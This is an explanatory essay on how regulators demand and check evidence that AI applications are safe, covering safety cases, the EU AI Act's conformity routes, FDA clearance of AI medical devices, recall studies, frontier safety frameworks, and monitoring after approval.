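Regulators of driverless vehicles have gone further with safety cases than regulators of most other AI applications. UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its latest edition, the third, dates from March 2023 and added driverless lorries. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

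UL 4600 provides criteria for assessing a safety argument and lists of things to consider, but doesn't prescribe the argument's form, according to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The extract in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* includes reasonably foreseeable misuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor. It describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add their own items. Ticking off every item on the lists therefore doesn't show that a vehicle is safe.

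The United Nations rules on driverless vehicles make the safety case a condition of approval. A UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent human driver. It must also have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring the vehicles after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

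The forum adopted two texts under separate treaties. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU's member states. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members do so. UN News had expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month. The other is a global technical regulation, which each country decides whether to put into its own law. Sidley, a law firm, thought the United States almost certainly would not, according to its account of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

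Under the draft that Sidley examined, the manufacturer must specify the roads, speeds, weather and lighting in which the system will drive. In the safety case, it must identify the hazards in those conditions and use evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads to show that the system handles them. Authorities can check whether the simulation is credible and demand more tests.

The draft has no numerical pass marks. It requires, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which no manufacturer could guarantee literally. Two authorities could therefore read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. American vehicle standards avoid this by setting objective tests, but nobody has devised a set of tests that covers everything a driver may meet. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations as well as motor sport,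 welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but warned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

### Looking for support instead of flaws

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence and the defence company QinetiQ, but the safety case missed the danger.

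In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who worked on it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems presented the work as finished with over 40% of the hazards still open and over 30% unclassified.

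The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format encourages this mistake, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't.

Writing down defeaters is a partial remedy, because the authors have to look for reasons they might be wrong. But they can choose easy ones. The medicines company might have listed "the server could fail" and answered it with a backup server, without asking where its test questions came from. Having someone else look for defeaters would help, ideally a person who gains nothing from the approval.

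Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand. The new name alone would probably change little, but shorter cases might help more, since a reviewer is more likely to notice an unaddressed hazard in 30 pages than in 3,000.

### How sure the whole case can make a regulator

Even an honest safety case doesn't easily produce the probability that the approval formula needs. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the chatbot's three sub-claims. The chance that all three are true is about 86% if the doubts are independent. It could be as low as 85% or as high as 95%, depending on how much the doubts overlap. A regulator that needs to be more than 90% sure can't tell from this whether to approve the chatbot.

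The problem is worse in longer cases. With 20 sub-claims, each 95% certain, the chance that all are true could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. The reviewer also has to allow for dangers that no sub-claim covers, such as misreading in the example.

Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate confidence in a whole argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined these methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They showed that the methods could give implausible results and found little evidence that any would be reliable in practice.

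In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose that reviewers instead ask mainly whether any credible new information would change the decision, and keep searching for defeaters until they are satisfied that none remains. This gives reviewers a definite task, but they must judge what counts as "credible", and they may stop searching because they have run out of ideas. The rough figures can still help a regulator find the weakest sub-claim, even if the regulator shouldn't trust the total.

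### Whether reviewers have the skill

Reviewing the chatbot's safety case requires an understanding of medicines, statistics, language models and how patients read instructions, and few people know all four subjects. Lee and colleagues note that the teams that do this work for AI often have no formal experience with safety cases.

One proposal is to use reusable templates that would require the author of a safety case to name any baseline or threshold, set quality criteria for the evidence, and list the changes that would make a new check necessary. Even an inexperienced reviewer could then see that a threshold was missing. But a template can't show whether the threshold is sensible, and an author can fill in every field without thinking much about the application. The safety case would still need input from someone who knows the application well, such as a pharmacist who knows how patients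 phrase their questions.

### Whether AI companies prove their safeguards sufficient

The medicines company probably bought its language model from a larger developer, and it may want to use that developer's safety work in its own case. Lee and colleagues describe the argument it might make, which is that the system follows a safety framework and that no system following the framework poses an unacceptable risk. The second claim needs proof, and the developers' published frameworks contain little of it.

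In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies for the non-profit SaferAI. These documents describe how each company will prevent catastrophes, such as someone using its model to make a biological weapon. The researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One or two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others reviewed them all.

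Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

Three of the criteria ask whether a company shows that its measures are enough:

| Measures | Highest score for proof | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Containment, such as security against theft of the model | 50% (Amazon) | 10% |
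| Deployment, such as refusals and filters against misuse | 25% (six companies) | 17.5% |
| Assurance that the model itself won't cause harm | 50% (OpenAI) | 0% |

To score well on deployment, a company would have to set a target in advance and present evidence that its safeguards reach it. For example, it might show by experiment that a certain amount of training makes the model resist 99.9% of attempts to get around its refusals. None of the 12 companies did this. The six that scored 25% mostly promised to gather evidence by testing their safeguards. Amazon scored 50% for using formal methods to verify some of its security measures. OpenAI also scored 50%, for describing what its assurance measures should achieve rather than proving that they achieve it.

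The scores measure what the companies published, and a company may have better evidence that it keeps private. They also depend on judgement, since one reader might give 25% where another gives 50%. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, but G42 scored 10% for proof on containment and 0% on deployment, so there is no sign of favouritism on those criteria. Some scores are out of date. Anthropic's apply to a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

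Even a framework with a perfect score would help the medicines company only a little. The company would still have to test whether its own chatbot passes questions about a child's paracetamol to a pharmacist, because proof that a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent is not evidence that it will do this.

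## Who must supply the proof and who checks it

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to sell the product, so it matters who else has to read the case and what that reader can do about a weak one. Legislators can choose among four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the provider submits before release | Who judges | If evidence is lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own assessment | Nothing for approval; it keeps a technical file and signs a declaration | The provider | It should not sell, but an authority may find out only later |
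| Accredited outside body | Technical file, quality procedures, test data on request | The body, which the provider pays | No certificate and no sale |
| Agency approval | An application with test results | A government agency | No sale until the provider supplies more |
| Liability afterwards | Nothing | A court, if somebody sues | The injured person usually loses |

One company can face several of these at once. The provider of the hospital's triage tool might need a certificate in Europe and an agency's clearance in the United States, and patients could still sue it in both places.

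### The provider's own assessment

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, Article 43 of the AI Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment alone. The maker of a CV-ranking tool, for example, must confirm that its quality management meets the act's requirements, that its technical documents show the tool meets them too, and that its design process and monitoring plans match those documents. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database. It must keep the documents for ten years, but no outsider has to read them before the first employer uses the tool.

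The act's preamble defends this choice on the grounds that professional certifiers still have little experience with such risks. The weakness is that the provider has an interest in the result. Suppose a provider could earn €2 million from a tool it never tested properly, and would be fined €15 million if an authority found out. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected fine is €750,000, and a provider that cares only about money would sell the tool. At 20%, the expected fine is €3 million, so selling the tool without proper testing would lose money on average. Self-assessment therefore depends on inspections after release.

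### An accredited outside body

Unlike providers of other Annex III systems, providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products. AI in a regulated product follows the procedure for that product, so the body that examines the triage tool as a medical device would also examine its AI.

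A notified body reviews the provider's quality management and technical documents. It can ask for training and test data, demand more tests or run its own, and request access to the model if all other checks are not enough. If it still lacks evidence, it refuses the certificate and gives its reasons. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years before the body must reassess the system.

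The provider chooses and pays the notified body, so a strict body may lose customers. A body can also check the wrong things. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone until inspectors discovered it in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law had not generally required the body to make unannounced visits or examine the implants. EU device law now requires unannounced visits. An AI provider could attempt a similar deception by submitting a safer version of its model than the one it sells.

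### Standards that came late

Whoever checks a system needs a more precise criterion than Article 9's "acceptable" risk, and harmonised standards are meant to supply one. Providers don't have to use these standards, but if a provider follows one, an authority that thinks the system falls short has to show why. This moves part of the burden of proof from the provider to the authority, which is reasonable only if the standard is good.

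In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament. One standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, while the others remained in development. A quality management standard can set out how the CV tool's provider should organise its testing and records, but not how many qualified applicants the tool may wrongly reject.

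Legislators cited the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Those for Annex III uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. On this view, providers without standards would have had to guess what the act required, and might have paid for assessments that they had to repeat once the standards appeared.

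In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes to it "more cosmetic than real", since they only give Brussels more time. The criticism is fair about the dates, because a later deadline makes no requirement clearer or cheaper to meet. But the standards organisations needed more time, and the delay will help if they finish early enough for providers to apply their work. Meanwhile, the delay leaves job applicants less protected, because companies can sell employers ranking tools without any assessment under the act for sixteen more months. Most tools already on the market at the deadline will stay outside the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly.

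### Three routes through the FDA

In the United States, a government agency decides whether most new kinds of medical device may be sold, but how much proof it requires depends on the review route.

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* explains that the manufacturer compares its device with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market. Both must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer's data must then show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests and software checks can be enough. The agency usually decides within 90 days and doesn't normally inspect the factory first. If the agency finds the devices too different or the data too weak, the manufacturer may not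 sell the new device, but can return with new data or try another route. For some devices, the manufacturer can send its file to a private reviewer that the FDA recognises, similar to a European notified body.

The triage tool could pass by matching an existing skin tool, even if nobody had checked whether patients benefited from either. Small losses could also add up. If each new tool missed one percentage point more melanomas than the tool it was compared with, and the tests were too small to detect the difference, the fifth successor of a tool that missed 10% would miss 15%. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, warn that risks may accumulate this way over generations of devices.

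A device without a predicate starts in class III, the highest risk class, however harmless it is. This happened to a powered arm exerciser controlled by brain signals, which the FDA moved to class II on request. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, a manufacturer making such a request, called De Novo, has to show that the general rules for devices, with special rules for the new type if necessary, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The probable benefits must also outweigh the probable risks. The agency aims to decide within 150 days of review. If the data are insufficient to determine whether the device meets these requirements, it declines the request, and the manufacturer may not sell the device. If it grants the request, later manufacturers can use the device as a predicate and rely on that review.

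Devices that remain in class III need full approval. The FDA (2021) puts a device in that class only if it knows too little about the device to rely on general or special rules, and the device sustains life, is of substantial importance to health or could pose an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer generally has to supply clinical evidence about its own device, because resemblance to another device is not enough for full approval.

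### What the cleared devices had behind them

Hardly any AI medical device has gone through the FDA's full approval process. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public documents of all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Of these, 877 had used the 510(k) route, 22 the De Novo route and 2 full approval. The documents reported a clinical study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24%) and did not specify either way for 180. Only 12 of the studies could be identified as randomised trials, though about half of the 505 reports did not give the study's design.

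Studies of what happened to patients are rarer still. Lin and colleagues examined 691 devices cleared by July 2023 and found three whose summaries reported patient outcomes such as survival. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues extended the search to December 2025 in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and 3 to trials that mainly measured outcomes such as deaths or serious illness.

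The figure of 34 is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the registrations through links in FDA summaries, so they would have missed any trial that a summary didn't link to. Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 prospective or randomised studies among fewer devices. Not every device needs a trial with deaths as its endpoint, since a hospital can judge software that measures the heart on a scan largely by its accuracy. But the triage tool's value depends on whether patients with melanoma get treatment sooner, and a test on stored photographs can't show that.

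### Recalls

The best-known study of what happened after clearance is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, August 2025). It matched 950 cleared devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices on the 510(k) route.

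Lee and colleagues then compared devices, adjusting for manufacturer type, clearance period and medical specialty. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that the US health department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

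The share of early recalls partly reflects the age of the devices, since the study ended before any device the FDA cleared in 2023 could be recalled in its third year. Large public companies may also sell more units of each device, giving faults more chances to appear, so their higher odds of recall don't prove that they test less carefully.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at recalls among the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had catalogued:

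| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Explicitly none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw recall rate was three times as high for devices without a clinical study as for devices with one. But devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, and most of the gap between devices with and without a study disappeared once Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences. For a typical combined device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates were very uncertain, with ranges from under 2% to over 12%.

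The evidence that testing prevents recalls is suggestive at best. Both studies draw on much the same list of devices, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Careful manufacturers may also be more likely both to test their products and to build reliable ones. Recalls are also a crude measure of harm. Lin and colleagues list recalls for problems ranging from low battery life to flipped scans that could lead to a wrong diagnosis. A tool that misses melanomas might never prompt a recall, because nobody would connect the late diagnoses with the software.

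### No check before release

Under liability alone, the provider submits no evidence, and an injured person's lawyer may be the first to assemble any. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) notes that the EU's new directive on defective products treats an AI system as a product and its provider as the manufacturer. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

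That helps a patient whose provider has withheld unfavorable test results. It helps less if the provider never ran the test, since a court can't order disclosure of results that don't exist. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly injury, damaged property and lost data. An applicant whom the CV-ranking tool rejected because of her sex would have to bring a discrimination claim under other laws.

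### The case for making developers prove safety

*Safe before sale* (2023), a paper from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, uses interviews with 20 experts and a literature review to examine what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. It recommends requiring government approval for foundation models, which are models that can do many different tasks. In critical or high-risk areas, it recommends that agencies that know the sector also approve particular uses. Companies would pay compulsory fees to the regulator, so that its budget would not depend on pleasing any one of them.

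In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Anna Lenhart and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, stress a different benefit of approval, the information it forces companies to produce. A company that can't sell a drug without a trial has a strong reason to run one, and doctors then learn things about the drug that they would otherwise have had to discover on their patients. The 510(k) figures suggest that the agency has to ask for this information to get it, because companies that only need to show similarity to an existing device will mostly submit evidence of that.

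*Affirmative Safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, explicitly places the burden of proof on developers of high-risk AI, who would have to show that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds. They would need evidence about both the system and the company, such as its security and emergency plans. The proposal matters most when tests are inconclusive, because a poor test that found no danger would not be enough to allow the product onto the market.

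### Cost, delay and the constitution

The Ada Lovelace Institute itself lists the main objections, which are that compliance is expensive and could therefore reduce the number of developers and help the large ones. If a trial costs €1 million, a company with 1,000 hospital customers can recover it by charging each €1,000, while a company with ten must charge each €100,000. The institute suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users, and help with compliance. Lighter requirements work for an application whose risk grows with the number of users, but patients at ten hospitals need an accurate triage tool as much as patients at a thousand do. Public funding for trials would deal with the cost without lowering the standard.

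The regulator also needs money and expertise. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has more than 1,000 staff and a revenue of £140 million, and the institute thinks an EU agency for AI would need far more. Much of the expertise is in the industry, so a regulator may come to rely on the companies it is supposed to judge.

In the United States, a rule requiring government approval before a company releases an AI model would also face legal obstacles. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a law first, because courts don't let agencies claim powers of major economic and political importance without clear permission. They also expect challenges based on freedom of speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a licensing rule that restricted him from publishing an encryption program he had written, and a federal court agreed that the software was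 a form of speech. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. They think approval rules would probably survive legal challenges, and they consider slow rulemaking a larger problem because an agency may take longer to write a rule than a company takes to replace the model.

Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous models, and a lawyer for an AI company would read the same cases less favourably. The legal difficulty also varies with the application. Congress gave the FDA power over medical devices in 1976, so the agency already has authority over the triage tool. A federal agency would need a comparable law to approve CV-ranking tools before sale.

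### When approval works

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator both makes a firm run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. This combination changes firms' behaviour well before any decision. They test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. A drug company also depends on future approvals, so it has reason to protect its reputation with the regulator.

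Carpenter and Ezell identify conditions that make this possible for medicines:

- the regulator can tell what the product is and which firm is responsible for it;
- researchers know most of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and how to measure them;
- the regulator can see which tests the firm has run;
- a firm can't easily develop or sell the product in secret;
- the number of firms is manageable, and doctors and insurers help to enforce the rules.

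The triage tool meets most of these conditions. It has a name, a manufacturer and one purpose. Biopsies reveal its mistakes, and a hospital is unlikely to buy a diagnostic tool that the law forbids. The most capable general-purpose models, which are the paper's subject, fit them much less well. Other people can modify these models after release, so it's unclear when a new product begins. Nobody has a full list of the harms, and a regulator may not learn about every test or even every model. Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible for such models. For example, training one takes so much computing power that suppliers might notice it, and a market with only a few developers would be easier to supervise.

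A regulator also has less leverage after it approves a product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. A regulator that accepts weak evidence in return for a promised study should expect to have trouble getting that study.

### Rules that only compliant providers would accept

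A regulator could also try to set the terms of entry so that providers with bad systems would choose to stay out. Suppose the triage tool must be right more than 90% of the time. The provider pays a fee of €90,000, and the regulator tests the tool on one randomly chosen photograph. If the tool is right, the provider receives a licence to earn up to €100,000. If it's wrong, the provider earns nothing. A provider whose tool is 95% accurate can expect to earn €95,000, which is more than the fee, so it gains by entering. At 80% accuracy, the expected earnings fall to €80,000, and the provider does better to stay out. A real scheme would use many photographs so that the result depended less on chance.

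*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that a scheme of this kind can attract every compliant provider and deter all the others exactly when the set of failing results is closed and convex. The set is closed if a system right at the limit counts as failing, and convex if any random mixture of failing systems also fails.

A rule that protects two groups separately can break the second condition. Suppose the tool has to be right more than 80% of the time on both light and dark skin. Tool A scores 100% on light skin and 70% on dark, and tool B scores the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each photograph to A or B at random scores 85% on both kinds of skin and passes. But its expected income is the average of what A and B would earn under the same licence, so if the terms are strict enough that neither A nor B can recover the fee, this compliant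 provider can't recover it either and stays out. If the terms are loose enough for this provider to make a profit, at least one of the failing tools would be profitable too.

The regulator could require the two scores to average more than 90%, which would exclude every tool that fails on either group. But this would also reject a tool that scored 88% on both, even though that tool satisfies the original rule. Singh and colleagues point out that checklists often have this problem, even when each item would work well by itself, because failing any one item means failing overall. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are a checklist of this kind.

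The theorem helps a regulator spot rules that no fee or licence can enforce perfectly. It assumes that providers know how good their systems are and compare their expected income with the fee. An overconfident provider would bring a bad tool to market and lose money, but customers would already have used it. The regulator therefore also needs a way to remove bad systems from the market.

### The dispute over Amodei's plan

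In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an American law on checking AI. The plan covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and would not decide whether a hospital may use a particular triage tool. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait of this kind on itself. Parekh describes the federal rules as a minimum, so states could demand more.

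Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control, often by keeping out competitors.

Amodei had also faced suspicion from people who want more regulation. Responding to the first part of the essay in September, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

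A rule can be good even if a company stands to gain from it. Outside testers and a government veto would constrain Anthropic too and take some decisions away from the industry. But the fixed costs of testing would be a greater burden for smaller developers, as they are for smaller makers of medical devices. Whether the plan would entrench the leading companies depends on who appoints and pays the testers, who sets the thresholds, and whether developers of less capable models must meet the same requirements.

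## Keeping an approval valid as systems change

An approval applies to one version of an application, tested on particular people in particular conditions. If the provider retrains the triage tool and the hospital buys new cameras after the trial, the trial results come from an older version of the tool used with different cameras. Someone then has to decide whether the approval still holds.

### Why old evidence stops applying

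Updates are the most obvious reason an approval may stop being valid. Li, Williams and colleagues (2023) write in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* that manufacturers face a trade-off, because frequent retraining improves a product but freezing it makes it easier to collect evidence that it is safe.

The company that sells the medicines chatbot probably rents its language model from a larger developer, which can alter the model or withdraw the old version without the company's agreement. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Few people need a chatbot for this task, but a safety case that relied on tests from March would have needed new tests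 by June.

Evidence that a system is safe can also become outdated when the software stays the same but the people it serves change. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis warning tool in April 2020. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients so much that the tool was raising false alarms.

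Finally, users find new uses for a system, and the provider may not hear about them. Nurses might start photographing rashes with a tool meant for moles, or the hospital might cancel appointments marked "not urgent" instead of postponing them.

### When a change requires a new assessment

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep managing risks for as long as the system is in use, but it requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification". The amended text from Osborne Clarke defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

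| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The provider retrains the triage tool as its original documents planned | No |
| The provider switches to an unplanned model that misses more melanomas than its declared limit | Yes, because the change affects compliance |
| The provider starts selling the tool for rashes, which it had not planned | Yes, because the intended purpose changes |
| The hospital buys new cameras | Probably not, because the AI system is the same |

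For the second change, the provider can't know whether the new model affects compliance without testing it, so it has to do much of the assessment just to find out whether one is required. A provider that wants to avoid finding out could call the update minor. For a CV-ranking tool, the provider itself decides whether the change is substantial and, if so, carries out the new assessment. If a notified body certified the system, that body has to examine such changes.

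The last change shows a larger gap, because the definition covers only changes to the AI system. A change in patients or equipment doesn't trigger a new assessment, even if it doubles the error rate. The act relies on risk management and monitoring to catch such changes.

### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer of an AI medical device in the United States can ask the FDA to approve future changes together with the device. To do this, it submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If an update stays within the plan and passes the plan's tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. Japan has allowed similar plans since 2020, according to Li and colleagues.

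Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in December 2022. The agency published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The device has to keep its intended use, so a manufacturer can't use a plan to turn a tool for moles into one for rashes.

A plan for the triage tool might contain two changes:

| Planned change | Test before release | Pass mark |
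|---|---|---|
| Retrain the tool on new photographs | 500 confirmed melanomas that the developers never used in training, 100 of them on dark skin | Sensitivity above 90% with 95% confidence, and no skin group more than 2 percentage points worse than before |
| Accept photographs from a new camera | 1,000 lesions photographed with both the old and new cameras | The same label for at least 98% of lesions |

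Suppose the retrained tool finds 470 of the 500 melanomas, or 94%. The margin of error is about 2 points, so the tool meets the first requirement. But it finds only 84 of the 100 melanomas on dark skin, while the old version found 88. The manufacturer can't release the retrained tool, although it may be better for most patients. With only 100 photographs, the drop could be due to chance, but the plan puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

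The manufacturer then adds more photographs of dark skin to the training data and tries again. Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely, so a good plan would limit the number of attempts or require new test data for each one.

These plans also limit the slow decline that can occur when each new device only has to match an earlier one. A competitor that uses the triage tool as its predicate has to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, rather than one updated later under the plan.

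The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after release. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. But where the provider assesses itself, nobody outside the company has to agree that the planned tests are strict enough. Under either law, a plan does not deal with changes in the patients unless it also includes tests on recent patients.

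### What incident reports catch

Providers of high-risk systems must also collect and review experience from use, which the act calls post-market monitoring, and report serious incidents to the authorities. A serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
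- a violation of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, a provider must normally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of infrastructure. For AI medical devices, this duty covers only violations of fundamental rights, because device law already requires manufacturers to report injuries.

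These deadlines help if a robot arm hits a worker, but they help less if the triage tool delays a melanoma diagnosis, because they start only when someone connects the late diagnosis with the software. Discrimination by a CV-ranking tool is even harder to report, since each rejection may look reasonable until somebody compares hundreds of them. Someone has to check a sample of ordinary cases to find harms like these.

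### How many cases to check

Suppose an application made errors in 2% of cases when the regulator approved it, and the hospital wants to know if that rate rises to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the increase. The number of randomly chosen cases it has to check is approximately:

**n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²**

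Here *p₀* is the old error rate and *p₁* the new one, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. With 0.02 and 0.04, the formula gives (0.230 + 0.165) / 0.02, or about 19.8, which squared is about **390 cases**. The hospital would expect about 8 errors among them if the error rate had not changed, and would raise the alarm at 13. Detecting a rise to 3% takes about 1,400 cases.

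Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. If the hospital checks 390 new cases every month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to 0.5% per test would bring the yearly chance below 6%, but each test would then need about 690 cases.

The calculation also assumes that the hospital learns promptly whether each result was right. Suppose the triage tool's miss rate doubles from 10% to 20% of melanomas. By the same formula, the hospital needs to know the outcomes for about 69 melanoma patients, which takes about four months at 200 such patients a year. If missed melanomas are discovered a year later, it takes about 16 months, and by then the tool has missed about 27 more melanomas than it would have at the old rate. For a group with only 10 melanoma patients a year, collecting 69 cases takes almost seven years.

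An employer using a CV-ranking tool may never learn whether rejecting an applicant was a mistake, because it doesn't see how that applicant would have done the job. It can monitor how many women and men the tool shortlists, but not how many good applicants the tool rejects.

A hospital can watch for faster signals, such as a sudden rise in the share of patients labelled "not urgent". That might mean the tool has got worse, or only that more healthy people are sending in photographs. Dermatologists would have to look at a sample of these cases to find out.

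### Permission in stages

A regulator can limit the harm from a wrong approval by allowing an application into use gradually. In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a product under an authority's supervision, on agreed terms. Article 60 of the AI Act also allows real-world trials outside sandboxes for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. These trials can normally last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. An authority has to approve the plan, and someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

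Some outputs are easy to reverse. During a trial, for example, an employer can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist. But if a patient waits three months because a triage tool mislabeled their case, the hospital can't undo the delay, so a dermatologist would have to check the tool's labels before they took effect.

### Utah's prescription pilot

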